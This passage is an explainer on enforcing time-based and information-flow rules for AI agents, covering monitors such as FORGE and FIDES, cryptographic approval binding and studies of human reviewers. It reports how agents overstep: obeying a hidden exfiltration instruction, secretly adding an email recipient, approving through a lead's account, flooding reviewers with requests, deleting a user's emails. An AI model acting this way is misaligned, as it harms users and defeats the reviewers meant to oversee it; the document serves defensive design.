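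Even a precise sentence can be translated incorrectly. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may attempt no more than three refunds on an account in an hour. The translation counts `request` events, and AWS says this makes denied refunds count toward the limit. But according to AWS's event documentation, the history records a denied call as an `error`, not a `request`. If so, an agent could make ten refund attempts that another rule denied and still have all three allowed attempts left. The compiler can't detect such a mistake, because `request` is a valid event name.

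A correct translation can also fail because of the policies around it. AWS's tool turned "do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified" into a `permit` with a condition. This works if no other policy permits transfers. If the document also says that supervisors may make transfers, the tool might produce a second `permit` without the condition, and a supervisor could skip the identity check. A `forbid` with an exception for verified callers would block transfers for unverified callers even if another policy permitted them.

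For plain Cedar policies, AWS says the authoring service uses automated reasoning to check safety conditions. That kind of analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions, so someone has to read and test those.

### Finding the mistakes

A rule is too loose if it permits a sequence of calls that it should block, and too tight if it blocks one that it should permit. A rule mistranslated from an English sentence can be too loose, too tight or both, and so can a faithful translation of a carelessly written sentence.

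| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose | The agent may change a payment's recipient to anyone | Try sequences that the policy should block |
| Too tight | Every cancellation needs a covered reason | Run the policy in log-only mode, and try sequences that it should permit |
| Mistranslated | A limit on attempts doesn't count denied calls | Translate the rule back into English without showing the original |

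AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings for AgentCore's log-only mode. One applies to a single policy while the others remain in force, and the other turns off enforcement for the whole policy engine. For each policy in log-only mode, AgentCore counts the calls the policy matched and the calls whose outcome it would have changed. If a new prohibition would have changed 40 outcomes in a week, someone can check whether those 40 calls were legitimate.

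A count of zero means the policy would have blocked none of the calls that went ahead that week, but a prohibition with the wrong tool name would also give a count of zero.

The count can also be misleading when the company tests several policies at once, because AgentCore compares each log-only policy with the active ones but not with the other log-only ones. Suppose the company puts both a new permission to publish and a new prohibition on unapproved publishing into log-only mode. Without an active permission, the monitor already denies every publication by default, so the prohibition appears to change nothing. The company could test the two together by making both active and switching the whole engine to log-only mode.

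In either mode, the log becomes less reliable after the first call that the policy would have blocked, because the call goes ahead and the agent's later steps build on its result. If the policy had been enforced, the agent might have asked for approval and then done something else.

Tests for loose rules have to include calls that the agent doesn't normally make. For rule 2, the company could run the sequence approve, edit, publish in a test environment and check that the monitor blocks the last step. It could also use the search from Sapien's evaluation, by giving a model the policy and a forbidden goal, such as publishing text that no officer has approved, and asking it to find a permitted route. If the model fails to find a route, one may still exist, but any route it finds is a specific fault that someone can fix.

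When the company is satisfied with a policy, it switches it from log-only to active. It should time this carefully for a temporal policy. AWS warns that updating one ends all open sessions on that engine, and that new sessions start with an empty history. Activation is an update, so if the company activated the policy at 06:30 on results day, the agent would probably lose the record of the previous evening's approval and have to ask a finance officer again before 07:00.

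## How can information be released in stages?

Rule 4 releases the quarterly figures to the auditors after approval and to the public at 07:00, and rule 5 keeps them from everyone else until then. These rules are hard to enforce because once the figures are in an agent's context (the text that the model receives at each step), they can influence whatever it writes next. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking access blocks future reads but doesn't control information the agent has already stored and can't recall information that has reached a recipient.

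A company can therefore delay an agent's access to the figures or restrict everything the agent does after reading them. An agent that orders packaging can do its job without the figures, so delay is enough. The results agent needs the figures to draft the announcement, so the company has to restrict what that agent does afterwards.

### Past reading limits later reading

Financial firms had this problem with human employees before it arose with AI agents. An analyst who has seen one oil company's plans must not then advise a competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turns this into a rule that a computer can enforce. The system groups files by company, and companies into classes of competitors. A user may open a file only if they have already opened files on that company, or have opened no files on any company in its class.

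Suppose the system holds files on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new user may open any of them. If she starts with Oil Company-A, she may also open Bank-A but never Oil Company-B. A colleague who starts with Oil Company-B is barred from Oil Company-A instead. The files' labels are the same for both users, so the system has to record which files each user has opened.

The rule can leave a firm short of analysts. A firm that covers five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. If all five have also opened files on Oil Company-A, none of them may open files on Oil Company-B.

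Restricting reading alone doesn't prevent leaks, because one user could copy Oil Company-A's plans into Bank-A's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company-B could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's file only if that user can't read confidential information about any other company. Kessler (1992) objected in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that this rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early on. He proposed instead adding walls as information moves.

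Brewer and Nash also insist that the history must belong to the human user, because if each program had its own, a user could read about both oil companies through two programs. Agent sessions create the same problem. An agent without long-term memory starts a new session without the old files, but the employee still remembers its earlier answers, so the wall should be based on the employee's history across all sessions.

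The restriction on the quarterly figures must eventually end, but this model has no way to end one. A user who has opened Oil Company-A's files can never open Oil Company-B's, except for information that has been sanitized to disguise which company it came from.

### Conditions attached to the data

Researchers call the deliberate release of secret information declassification. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification rules by what a program may release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule that covers only one of these can fail. For example, a rule may let a shop log up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, a few purchases reveal the whole number.

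Some "when" rules make a secret too slow to compute or very unlikely to leak. Others tie the release to another event, such as sending a software key only after the customer has paid. Rule 4 is of this last type. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a notation by Chong and Myers that lists successive audiences with a condition before each. In that style, rule 4 is:

finance —[approved]→ auditors —[approved and after 07:00]→ public

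The condition "approved" appears twice because someone may edit the announcement after the auditors have seen it.

Broberg and Sands (2006), in *Flow Locks*, use conditions that can open and close. Their policy {High; paid ⇒ Low} lets people with high clearance read some data at any time, and people with low clearance read it while the lock "paid" is open. In their auction example, bidder B may see A's bid only after B has bid. B's bid opens a lock, and the start of the next auction closes it, so that an old bid doesn't unlock a new one. The company's policy could be:

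{Finance; approved ⇒ Auditors; approved, released ⇒ Public}

An approval opens the lock "approved" and an edit closes it, which keeps the auditors from reading the new text, although they have already read the old text. The method allows for this by letting a program keep using data that it read while a lock was open. Broberg and Sands later added roles in *Paralocks*, which would suit a rule about "any finance officer".

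Similar rules can govern personal information. In 2006, Barth, Datta and colleagues proposed writing privacy laws in temporal logic, as conditions on who may send whose details to whom. One such rule, which works like rule 2, allows a website to collect a child's details only if a parent has consented and has not since revoked it.

Flow locks depend on checking the whole program before it runs. Broberg and Sands chose this approach because watching a running system doesn't generally show that a leak is about to happen. For example, a program might write "true" to a public file if a secret is true and "false" otherwise. Neither write copies the secret, but the choice between them reveals it. The order for 5,000 boxes can reveal a good quarter in the same way. An agent chooses each call as it goes, so there is no finished program to check, and a monitor has to rely on the calls made so far.

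### Which events may have influenced which

FORGE, the monitor from Palumbo and colleagues, keeps a graph whose points are the agents' messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. Arrows run from each tool call to its result, and from the result to whatever uses it. When a model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's context.

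The graph differs from a log once several agents work at the same time. Suppose a travel agent, also a language model, is booking rooms while the results agent works on the accounts:

| Time | Event | Could the accounts have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The results agent reads the accounts | Yes |
| 9:05 | The travel agent emails a hotel | No |
| 9:10 | The results agent sends the travel agent a message | Yes |
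| 9:15 | The travel agent emails the hotel again | Yes |

In the log, both emails come after the reading, so a rule about order would block both. In the graph, no path leads from the accounts to the 9:05 email, but the 9:10 message creates a path to the later email, even if it only asks for a room on Tuesday.

Palumbo and colleagues illustrate their policies with an agent that has to summarize a vendor's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to send the email. In Datalog, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", the policy is as follows, with renamed variables:

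```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The monitor reaches its decision in four steps:

1. The vendor's document is untrusted input, so the event that returned it is tainted.
2. The confidential file is sensitive input, so the event that returned it has a secret.
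3. The email depends on both events, so both labels pass to it.
4. The email is also going outside the company, so the last rule applies and FORGE blocks it.

The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning they refer to themselves, so a label can pass along a chain of any length. If the agent gave its notes to a second agent, which summarized them for a third, the third agent's email would still have both labels.

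In a small test of this policy, the document included a claim that a mandatory audit required the agent to forward secret merger plans. GPT-4.1 mini sent the plans in all five trials when only its instructions forbade this, and in none with FORGE. It also completed a harmless email task in all five trials with FORGE. FORGE increased the average time per task from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds.

### Rules 4 and 5 as dependence

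The vendor policy blocks an email only if the agent has also read something untrusted. Rule 5 has no such exception, since an agent can leak the figures without any attacker. For rule 4, the company can adapt a policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for a coding agent, which may publish code only after a security scan has covered every edit. In simplified Datalog, the two rules are:

```
MayDepend(x, y) :- DependsOn(x, y).
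MayDepend(x, z) :- DependsOn(x, y), MayDepend(y, z).

// Rule 5
Deny(a) :- EmailToOutsider(a), MayDepend(a, r), ReadAccounts(r),
           not Released().

// Rule 4
Covered(e)  :- Edit(e), Approval(p), MayDepend(p, e).
Uncovered() :- Edit(e), not Covered(e).

Deny(a) :- ShareWithAuditors(a), Uncovered().
Deny(a) :- Publish(a), Uncovered().
Deny(a) :- Publish(a), not ReleaseTimeReached().
```

The first draft counts as an edit, so the agent can't publish text that nobody has reviewed. FORGE has no built-in way to represent time, so either the company's software has to supply `ReleaseTimeReached` or a plain clock condition in Cedar can check the release time.

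`Released` should also come from outside the graph, because whether the figures are public doesn't depend on which agents have been told. If the policy required an email to depend on the publication, the travel agent would still be blocked at noon because nobody had told it that the results were out.

Rule 4 shows another difference between order and influence. Suppose the results agent sends Dev the text at 10:00, a second agent edits it at 10:05, and Dev's approval arrives at 10:10. In the log, the approval comes after the edit, so a rule that checked only whether an edit followed the approval would allow publication of text that Dev never saw. In the graph, no path leads from the edit to the approval, so the edit is uncovered and FORGE blocks the publication.

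But the graph can also make an approval cover too much. FORGE draws an arrow whenever one event might have influenced another, and Palumbo and colleagues consider extra arrows the safer error because they lead to more blocking. That is true for rule 5, where dependence leads to a denial, but under rule 4, dependence on an edit makes an approval valid. If the agent produces version 8 and then sends Dev version 7 by mistake, the review request depends on everything in the agent's context, including the latest edit. Dev's approval would then seem to cover version 8, so the company still needs to compare version numbers.

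For an agent that works alone, the rule 5 policy is barely better than a ban on outside email. Once the agent reads the accounts, all its later messages depend on them, so FORGE would block even a harmless email to a hotel. The company can avoid this by giving the booking to another agent that has not yet received anything from the results agent.

The model can also write the message again with less in its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that finds which earlier messages influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from only those messages. If the hotel email doesn't need the accounts, the new version no longer depends on them.

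Palumbo and colleagues use a related method with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. A manager's agent asks whether Alex is free this week, and Alex's personal agent drafts a reply that explains when he is busy and why, mentioning doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. A second model objects to the reasons. The first model then rewrites its draft without access to Alex's notes, so it can remove private details but has no source for new ones. The final reply gives only the times. The method depends on the second model noticing the private details, and it may miss them.

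### Keeping the figures out of the planner's context

An agent can also handle data without reading it. In CaMeL, a 2025 system from Debenedetti and colleagues, one component plans the steps and another processes the data. According to Zhou and Zhang, CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values depend on which and checks the policy at each tool call.

FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, hides data only when it needs to. If a tool result is more secret or less trusted than what is already in the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Sending the accounts to the auditors would then work as follows:

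1. The planner calls the tool that reads the accounts. FIDES stores the result and returns the name `#read_accounts_0`.
2. The planner calls the sharing tool with that name as an argument.
3. FIDES replaces the name with the accounts, checks whether the auditors may read them, and runs the tool.

The planner can email a hotel before or after this, because its context contains no figures. It can also have the announcement drafted from the accounts by passing the variable to a separate model that has no tools. FIDES stores the draft in a new variable with the same restrictions.

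FIDES can express those restrictions as a set of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. FIDES allows an email only if every recipient is in the set. For rule 4, the company would start with the finance officers, then add the auditors after approval and everyone at 07:00. Costa and colleagues describe fixed sets, but note that a policy could also refer to the sequence of earlier actions.

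The design works well when the next step doesn't depend on the data. But if the agent should ask for an extra check when revenue has halved, the planner needs some information about the revenue. It can open the variable, which extends the restriction to its whole context, or it can ask the separate model a yes-or-no question. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may treat such answers as safe, because one bit leaves little room for an attacker's instructions or stolen data.

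For rule 5, even a one-bit answer can reveal too much. A supplier or a trader would like to know the answer to "Did profits rise?", and twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one value from about a million. Zhou and Zhang raise a related objection about authority. The answer to "Is this draft approved for external release?" is also a single bit, but it can decide whether confidential data leave the company, so it should count only if it comes from someone entitled to give it.

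Even without such questions, the guarantee covers only direct flows, so an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but rejected it because it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

### Results on security, customer service and several agents

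Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Sapien's developers also used. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FIDES's policy on AgentDojo, but ran it in FORGE with the benchmark's ordinary GPT-4o agent. They compared it with their own policy, which checks where an action's arguments come from. For example, an email's recipient must appear in the user's request or in a trusted record. The policy also requires that the user asked for that kind of action. In the runs below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. An attack doesn't count as successful if FORGE blocked all the calls it needed.

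| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's policy on arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

Both policies in FORGE stopped nearly all attacks, but agents completed far fewer tasks under them. They completed the fewest under FIDES's policy, which blocks any consequential action once the context contains anything untrusted. The comparison is unfair to FIDES as a whole system because the ordinary agent reads every tool result, while FIDES would have hidden many of them in variables.

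The policy on arguments, though successful elsewhere, wouldn't enforce rule 5 either. If an employee asked the results agent to email a supplier, the address would come from the request, so the policy would allow the email no matter what it revealed about the quarter.

The policy on arguments must sometimes account for the agent's earlier actions. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE uses the listing to work out which file that is. After the deletion, a new listing would show the next file as the largest, and an attacker could have the agent delete that one too. FORGE therefore blocks a deletion if any listing so far shows a different file as the largest.

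All the attacks that still succeeded in these two configurations made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. Like Agent-C, FORGE doesn't check final answers, so an employee could ask the results agent how the quarter went and pass on the reply.

The customer-service tests ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under written rules for an airline and a shop. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those. GPT-5.2 gained the most on the airline tasks, from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81%.

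Small differences in these results may be due to chance, because GPT-5.2 succeeded four times in a row more often, by 12.9 percentage points, even on the airline tasks where FORGE never blocked it.

The multi-agent test is closer to the situation the graph was designed for. Five kinds of agent work together to judge whether a type of drug causes a particular health outcome. An agent must register for approval before it queries a US government database of drug labels, and an approval from an earlier session doesn't count.

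The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. They answered all 15 questions correctly in both cases, but FORGE raised the average time per run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The test shows that FORGE can tie an approval to one agent's session. It provides little evidence about review, because each blocked query was followed by an instruction to keep requesting approval until the agent received it.

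### Who decides that the figures are public?

A monitor can enforce rule 5 by banning outside email for the rest of the session, by tracking dependence, or by keeping the figures out of the planner's context. The Dogwood policy for rule 5 uses the session ban but lifts it when the agent publishes the announcement.

| Design | What it blocks needlessly | What it misses | What ends the restriction |
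|---|---|---|---|
| Session ban after reading | Every harmless email to an outsider | Figures that arrive another way, such as in a colleague's message | The event named in the rule, such as publication |
| Dependence graph (FORGE) | Harmless emails from any agent that the accounts may have influenced | Events that FORGE doesn't record, and figures in a final answer | An approval in the graph, or a fact that the company supplies |
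| Separate planning (CaMeL, FIDES) | Tasks in which the next step depends on the hidden data | What outsiders can infer from the agent's choice of calls | A change to the permitted readers, or an exception for short answers |

In each design, the company has to decide whose approval ends the restriction. Palumbo and colleagues give an example in which a client asks about an unreleased product. FORGE holds back the answer until the graph contains a vice-president's approval that leads to it. If the vice-president refuses or doesn't reply, the client gets nothing, however the agent words its answer. The results agent can itself end the session ban by publishing, but only after a finance officer has approved the text, and not before 07:00.

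The company also has to decide which information counts as released. The accounts may contain sales by customer and forecasts for the next quarter, which the announcement leaves out. If `Released` became true for the whole file at 07:00, the agent could email those figures to a supplier. FIDES can label each field of a tool result separately, so the company could release revenue and profit and keep the rest restricted. The finance officer would then need to approve the list of fields to release as well as the text of the announcement.

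## How should a required review be written into a policy?

A finance officer's approval gives the auditors access to the announcement and lets the agent publish it from 07:00 on results day. The simplest condition for requiring this approval, "an approval happened earlier", is too weak. It is also true if the officer approved a different text, if the agent gave the approval itself through the officer's account, or if the agent has already used the approval once.

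### What an approval must be tied to

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two tests for an approval. Someone who has taken control of the agent must not be able to produce it, and it must commit to exactly the action that runs. In practice, the record of an approval needs five details:

| Detail | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | Dev approves an email to the auditors, and the agent adds another recipient before sending it |
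| Version reviewed | Dev approves `results.pdf`, and the agent saves new text under the same file name |
| Authorised reviewer | The agent approves the text through Dev's account |
| Expiry | Tuesday's approval still permits publication on Thursday, after the auditors have found a mistake |
| Number of uses | The agent pays an invoice, receives no confirmation and pays it again |

Kodathala and colleagues found some of these faults in released software. They examined ten runtimes, the software packages developers use to run agents. In eight, they could measure how firmly an approval was tied to a call, and in four of those eight, someone could change the call after it was approved. In five runtimes, restoring an earlier saved state let the agent use the same approval twice.

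An approval should contain the recipient's address, not just a name. If Dev approves an email to "the auditors" and someone then edits that contact, the email could go to an address Dev didn't approve. A file's contents can also change while its name stays the same, so the approval should include a hash of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing even a comma produces a different one.

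The reviewer's identity is harder to establish. One fintech startup required someone other than the author to review each change to its main code. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that, of 263 changes merged after software began enforcing this rule, 71 rested solely on an approval that an agent submitted through the technical lead's account. A policy that checked only the approver's role would have accepted all 71. Such records can also matter outside the engineering team. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studies agents that act through people's accounts at a fintech startup where a review gate served as evidence of compliance.

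The monitor has to check that an approval is still valid when the tool runs, not when the agent queues a message. Zhou and Zhang warn that if an operation is delayed, the approval under which the agent prepared it can expire before the operation runs.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter limits in a system that Microsoft engineers built for cloud networks. Temporary rights to change a configuration last at most eight hours, and an approval by several people covers only one operation. Agents can't start that approval process. When an agent identifies a fix, it has to hand the work to a procedure that people have already written and tested.

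### How a signature ties the details together

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol in which a person signs one exact operation and a separate program, the custodian, carries it out. The custodian also holds whatever password or key the operation needs, so the agent never has it. For the quarterly results, the operation o might contain:

```
act:    type         = use
        target       = the website's publishing key
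        scope        = publish the text with hash 9f2c...
bind:   redeemer     = the custodian
valid:  expiry       = 18:00 on 22 July 2027
        multiplicity = 1
```

"Multiplicity" is the number of times the custodian may perform the operation. The protocol then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes o. The custodian creates a random value r, which it will accept only once, and sends both to Dev's phone.
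2. The phone displays the details of o. If Dev approves, the phone calculates β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins values together, and signs β with a key that never leaves the phone. The label is a fixed text that stops anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose.
3. The custodian marks r as used, checks the expiry, and recalculates β from the operation it has received. If anyone has changed the text's hash or the expiry, the result differs and the signature doesn't match.
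4. The custodian publishes the text and tells the agent the outcome.

The approval also contains a key that the custodian needs to unlock the stored publishing key, so a thief who copied the custodian's storage couldn't use the copy to publish anything. Yu and colleagues report that their implementation adds less than a millisecond per call, not counting the time a person takes to decide.

The signature shows whose key approved the operation, but not whether that person wrote the announcement. To enforce rule 1, the company would have to register only finance officers' keys and compare the signer with the list of authors. The protocol also relies on the phone showing every detail of o and the custodian doing exactly what o describes. If o named the file but not its hash, Dev's signature would be valid for any text in that file.

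Other designs also tie approval to the exact call. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that stores the proposed call, has the reviewer's phone sign its hash, and runs the stored call when the agent asks again. If the agent sends different arguments the second time, the gateway runs nothing. In their tests, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents, which hashes the whole action, also rejected calls that changed after approval.

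### How to reach the reviewer

An approval in the agent's own chat doesn't count as independent, because the agent may be able to write the question and someone other than its owner may be able to answer it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. It received two confirmations, both from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

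Step-up authentication asks for stronger proof of identity when a request is risky. RFC 9470, the OAuth standard for this, lets a service refuse a call and state how strong or recent the user's login must be. The user logs in again, perhaps with a passkey, and the software repeats the call with a new token. The new login shows that Dev was present a minute ago, but not which announcement Dev approved.

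Out-of-band authorization requests the reviewer's approval through a separate channel. The OpenID standard for this is CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication). The agent's software sends a request for permission to the login server, the server sends a prompt to Dev's phone, and the software receives a token if Dev agrees. To tie the token to one announcement, the company can combine CIBA with a rich authorization request that includes a hash of the announcement's text.

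European payment rules already require this kind of connection, called dynamic linking. When a customer approves a remote payment, the authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

Sending an approval request to a separate phone helps little if the agent writes the text shown there. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. Fifteen language models acted as reviewers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the second recipient, but all 15 refused it when they read a description that the gateway had generated from the call. Across all the attacks, the gateway's description raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%, although they also refused 16% of harmless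 requests that resembled attacks. Placeholder text in the test material caused most of those refusals.

The second device, however, made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer. These tests involved no human reviewers, so they show what a description makes visible but not how often people notice it.

### Do reviewers look before they approve?

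*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, for example by deleting data or exposing a password.

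Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But developers who inspected diffs, which show each changed line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

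Usage data support this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which is more telling, although people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

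To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. The testers also weren't working on code they cared about, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

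Reviewers did better in the experiment from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, they caught 45% of the violations. However, judging requests was their only task, and violations were frequent. In Anthropic's study, the one dangerous prompt interrupted other work after a series of harmless ones, which is closer to how people normally use a coding agent.

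### Fewer requests and better descriptions

Asking users for approval less often can reduce approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit files in the current project, without asking. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, and the agent consults the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

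In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as an earlier approval of a similar action. A policy that requires only that an approval happened earlier has the same flaw. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

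The software must also limit how often an agent can request approval. In seven runtimes where Kodathala and colleagues could test this, nothing stopped an agent from sending many requests at once to raise the chance that the reviewer would approve one. Their own gateway limits requests, but flooding a simulated human reviewer with them still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

Another remedy is to describe in the prompt what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command but not its effect on the user's files.

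The experiment with 80 volunteers measured how much such information helps. Each group of 20 used a different approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
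| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For example, the last screen showed the reviewer that an attachment contained raw invoice rows, although the user had allowed only totals to leave the company. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Whether stating the combined effect helped further is uncertain, since the adjusted improvement of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

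A preview can also help a reviewer decide where to spend time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts could show whether an action can be undone. The agent can restore an earlier draft of the quarterly results, but investors who have read the published figures will still know them. Dev's screen should therefore show the changes since the last approved text, where the results will be published, and a warning that publication is irreversible.

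### Standing rules for routine cases

A standing rule settles a decision in advance, so the agent doesn't have to ask each time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action separately. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

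The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. People may have wanted some of these actions, which included phoning the airport to confirm a flight and buying $12 travel insurance.

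A rule can also be too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that lets a user grant narrower permissions, such as searches in one folder, or emails with certain attachments to certain recipients. If the agent later searches another folder, ConLeash asks the user again.

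On 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond earlier permissions. In a study with 16 people, users chose ConLeash's limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "always allow" for a whole tool in the ordinary version. The study is too small to show how people would choose after months of use.

Software shouldn't create standing rules just because someone keeps clicking "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

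The company can use standing rules to let the agent read the accounts and save drafts, and require a finance officer's approval only for sharing or publishing them. The officer will then get few requests each quarter, so fatigue should be less of a problem, unless the same officer also approves hundreds of payments. The company can measure whether officers still catch mistakes by occasionally sending them a draft with a planted error, through a test version of the publishing tool that can't reach the website.

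### Article 14(5) and the two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a review before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a list. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

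The two-person rule doesn't apply yet. The Act's requirements for such systems were due to take effect in August 2026, the date that Li and colleagues still gave in May. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it delays sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 14 is in section 2, and the systems subject to its two-person rule are listed in Annex III, so the rule applies from that date.

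Suppose that, where the law permits it, a stadium uses face recognition to find people it has banned, and an agent can cancel their tickets. In the temporal logic used for rules 1 to 3, the condition for acting on match m is:

```
cancel(m) ⇒ ∃p ∃q ( p ≠ q ∧ qualified(p) ∧ qualified(q)
                    ∧ formerly confirm(p, m)
                    ∧ formerly confirm(q, m) )
```

The requirement that p ≠ q prevents one employee from confirming twice. But the formula covers only part of what Article 14(5) requires:

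| Requirement | What a policy can check | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Two natural persons | Two signatures from different people's registered keys | That a person, not an agent, used each key |
| Competence, training and authority | Job roles and training dates | That the reviewers can judge this image |
| Separate verification | That the system hid each decision until both people had answered | That they didn't discuss the match beforehand |
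| Verification before any action | That both confirmations came before the agent's call | That a guard didn't act on the match without using the system |

A complete record of a review doesn't prove that the review took place. A system can require a reviewer to open the image and give a reason, but the reviewer can do both without comparing the faces. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar problem with automated reviews, in which a system could count a second model's cancelled review as completed.

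How much a second reviewer helps depends on how well each one checks. If two reviewers work independently and each misses a share m of the errors, together they catch a share of 1 − m². People in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, and at that rate two reviewers would catch about 25%. At the 24.2% miss rate of the best screen in the volunteer experiment, they would catch about 94%. Rates for face matching may differ because it is a different task. The formula also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but two people who see the same blurred image may make the same mistake. Each may also check less carefully because someone else is checking.

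## What must be true of the recorded history?

A review protects the company only if the monitor has a correct record of it when the agent acts. The same applies to every history condition. A correct rule can still produce the wrong decision if events are missing from the history, arrive late or are split across separate histories.

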